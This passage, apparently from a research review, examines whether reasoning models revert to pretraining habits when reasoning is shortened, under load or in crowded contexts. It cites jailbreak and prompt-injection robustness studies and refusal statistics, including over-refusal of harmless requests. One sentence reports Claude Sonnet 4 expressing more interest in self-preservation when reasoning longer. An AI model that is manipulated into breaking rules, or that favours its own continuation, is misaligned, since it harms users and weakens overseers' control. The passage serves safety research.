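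Similarity doesn't prove that the earlier model caused the unsafe answers either. Safety training changes refusals much more than ordinary helpful text, and an unsafe answer often reads like ordinary help. Both versions might therefore give it similar probabilities, whatever caused the student to produce it. The method may also work partly by favouring refusals. The maths and knowledge tests wouldn't necessarily reveal this, because they don't measure how often a student refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. The study didn't vary reasoning length, so it can't show whether less reasoning makes students more like their earlier versions.

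### When shorter reasoning makes models less safe

OpenAI's tests suggest that models trained to reason about rules need time to apply them. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues varied how much two o1 models reasoned while people and programs tried to make them break rules (*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, 2025). More reasoning generally made the models harder to manipulate. Forty human testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts to get a violation from o1-preview at the lowest reasoning level and 22.6 at the highest. At the three levels in between, the average ranged only from 15.6 to 16.8.

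More reasoning helped most clearly when the rules were unambiguous. When it was unclear whether an answer would break a rule, more reasoning often made no difference. In some maths tasks, very short reasoning protected the model, apparently because the model couldn't carry out the extra calculation that the attacker wanted. The experiments didn't include base models. The simplest reading is that models with less reasoning time had less chance to apply the rules they had learned, which needn't make them answer like base models.

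Wu and colleagues found a similar split in open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and limits from 100 to 16,000 reasoning tokens. In one test, they put an unrelated instruction inside a document and told the model to ignore any such instructions. QwQ-32B ignored the unrelated instruction about 35% of the time with a limit of 100 tokens, compared with 75% at 16,000. But the limit barely affected how often models refused harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every limit.

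Instruction tuning teaches models to follow instructions, so a model that obeys an instruction in a document has not necessarily lost its post-training. With little reasoning, QwQ may have still followed instructions but lost the ability to decide which one took priority. A base model would be more likely to continue the document than to carry out the instruction. Comparing the replies would help show which of these QwQ was doing.

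### When shorter reasoning makes models safer

In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that removing the reasoning could almost eliminate harmful answers. They gave 310 harmful requests to DeepSeek's R1 models under four conditions. The models reasoned normally, skipped reasoning, started from a short sentence saying that they could answer without much thought, or had to keep reasoning after they tried to stop. The table shows the share of replies that an automated classifier judged safe.

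| Model | Normal reasoning | No reasoning | Short reasoning | Extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | 19.2% | 95.2% | 71.2% | 31.0% |
| R1-8B | 46.6% | 99.7% | 98.1% | 61.3% |
| R1-14B | 42.8% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 73.2% |
| R1-70B | 55.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 86.9% |

These results are hard to explain as reversion to pretraining. DeepSeek built R1-8B from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, so its safe answers can't be left over from Meta's safety training. Base models in the earlier studies also gave far more harmful answers than R1-8B did. Jiang and colleagues think the R1 models have a strong safety "instinct" that reasoning can override, and a fast habit learned in post-training seems the most likely source of the safe answers. R1-70B is different because DeepSeek built it from an instruction-tuned Llama model. Without reasoning, it may have gone back to that model's habits, but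 those also came from post-training.

Part of the improvement comes from the scoring, though. Jiang and colleagues judged the reasoning and the answer together, so unsafe reasoning could lower a model's score even when the answer was safe. In a separate breakdown of the R1 models' replies to these requests, 22.4% had unsafe reasoning and a safe answer. But only 63.5% of all the answers were safe, so dropping the reasoning from the score can't explain rates near 100%. The comparison also left out harmless requests, so it doesn't show whether the models without reasoning refused everything that looked suspicious.

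In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested four reasoning models on both harmful and harmless requests. They ran each prompt 32 times with reasoning on and 32 times with it off, then compared the majority decisions, which matched for between 70% and 97% of prompts. In Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning, turning reasoning off tended to make the models refuse more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Automatic refusal would produce this pattern, whereas a return to the base model should reduce both kinds of refusal.

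GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, changed in the opposite direction. With its reasoning off, it tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless requests, as we would expect if it were reverting to its pretraining. Its refusals may depend more on reasoning because OpenAI trained it differently. Without a comparison with its base model, we can't rule out that it only lost a trained procedure.

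Ri and colleagues found that it was usually clear very early whether a model would refuse. A simple classifier could predict this from the model's internal state at the first reasoning token. When they generated several answers from only the first 20% of the reasoning, the answers mostly agreed. A moderate cut in reasoning should therefore change few refusals. They don't know whether these early decisions come from pretraining or a later stage, since post-training could have taught the model to decide before it starts reasoning.

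Results also vary with model size. *SafeRBench* (2025) switched reasoning on and off in Qwen3 models and found that reasoning made the smallest and largest models riskier but mid-sized ones safer. *UtilityBench* (2026) tested whether models answer or decline questions appropriately. With reasoning on, models got more of the answerable questions right but also answered more questions that they should have declined.

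The conflicting results make sense if the effect of less reasoning time depends on what a model has learned to do while reasoning. When reasoning stops early, a model that has learned to check rules loses that check, while one that has mostly learned to solve problems may lose the steps in which it works out how to fulfil a harmful request. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) found that models seldom explored unsafe ideas in their reasoning, but when they did, their final answers tended to become more harmful. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra computation adds most to the robustness of models that are already robust. Those models should therefore lose the most robustness under a short reasoning limit, and their training would explain that loss better than a pull from pretraining would.

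### Stereotypes without reasoning

Tests of social bias provide better evidence for the hypothesis. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, used a task based on a psychological test of automatic associations. For example, a model receives a mixed list of career and family words and pairs each one with a man's or a woman's name. The bias score is the share of career words paired with the man's name plus the share of family words paired with the woman's name, minus 1. Fully stereotyped answers score 1, and an even split scores 0.

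They ran 15 such tests 50 times each on four families of models. The table shows the average scores.

| Models | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (off) and o3 (on) | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The Claude result is more useful than the GPT result because it compares the same model with reasoning on and off. The model's answers were much more stereotyped with reasoning off. Similarly, the racial bias of trained players in the shooting experiment seemed to return under cognitive load.

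Apsel and Jones then tested words such as "cause", which is neutral but often appears beside words for bad things, such as "damage" or "illness". Reasoning did not reduce these associations, so it doesn't seem to weaken everything that models learn from word patterns. Claude may use its reasoning to recognise a stereotype and apply a rule against it, in which case turning the reasoning off would let the older association affect its answer.

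That would be a form of reversion, but the experiment doesn't establish it because Apsel and Jones didn't test base models. Claude's score without reasoning could be above or below its base model's. Gemini and Llama showed no change, which also suggests that the effect depends on a developer's training. Apsel and Jones cite other studies in which reasoning increased bias on more direct tests.

Shorter reasoning can also preserve earlier tendencies that are correct. In prediction tasks, *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that longer reasoning moved models away from reasonable priors and towards plausible but misleading clues. These priors needn't come from pretraining alone. The paper also found that Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more interest in self-preservation when it reasoned for longer.

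### Long and crowded contexts

Experimenters can also give a model a second task, as psychologists do with people. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) gave five models extra work alongside reasoning problems. Counting keywords lowered accuracy on maths problems from 88.3% to 82.2%, but remembering three words had no clear effect. Memory tasks may not burden a model much because the words stay in its prompt, where it can look them up again. Scrambling the order of statements across problems lowered maths accuracy far more, from 89.5% to 55.1%. These results show that crowded prompts can impair a model, but they don't show what happens to behaviour learned in post-training.

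Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) measured refusals in *When Refusals Fail* by giving models harmful and harmless tasks that required software tools and adding up to 200,000 tokens of irrelevant text. When the added text was random, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to 40%, while its score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%. GPT-5 kept a high refusal rate, although the researchers tested the longest contexts only on harmful tasks.

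Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, or by about half according to the main text. Its score on harmless tasks also fell to zero, and it became much worse at completing harmful ones. Together, these results look more like a general breakdown than a return to the base model, although the drop in refusals alone would fit a return.

The kind of added text mattered too. GPT-4.1-nano completed more of the harmful tasks after passages of fiction or Wikipedia than after random tokens, and fewest after a list of other tasks. Competing instructions therefore seem to have disrupted the model more than familiar prose did. If long contexts pulled models back towards pretraining, ordinary prose might be expected to have the strongest effect, since it most resembles pretraining text. But the scores combine ability with willingness to help, so they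 can't rule out such a pull.
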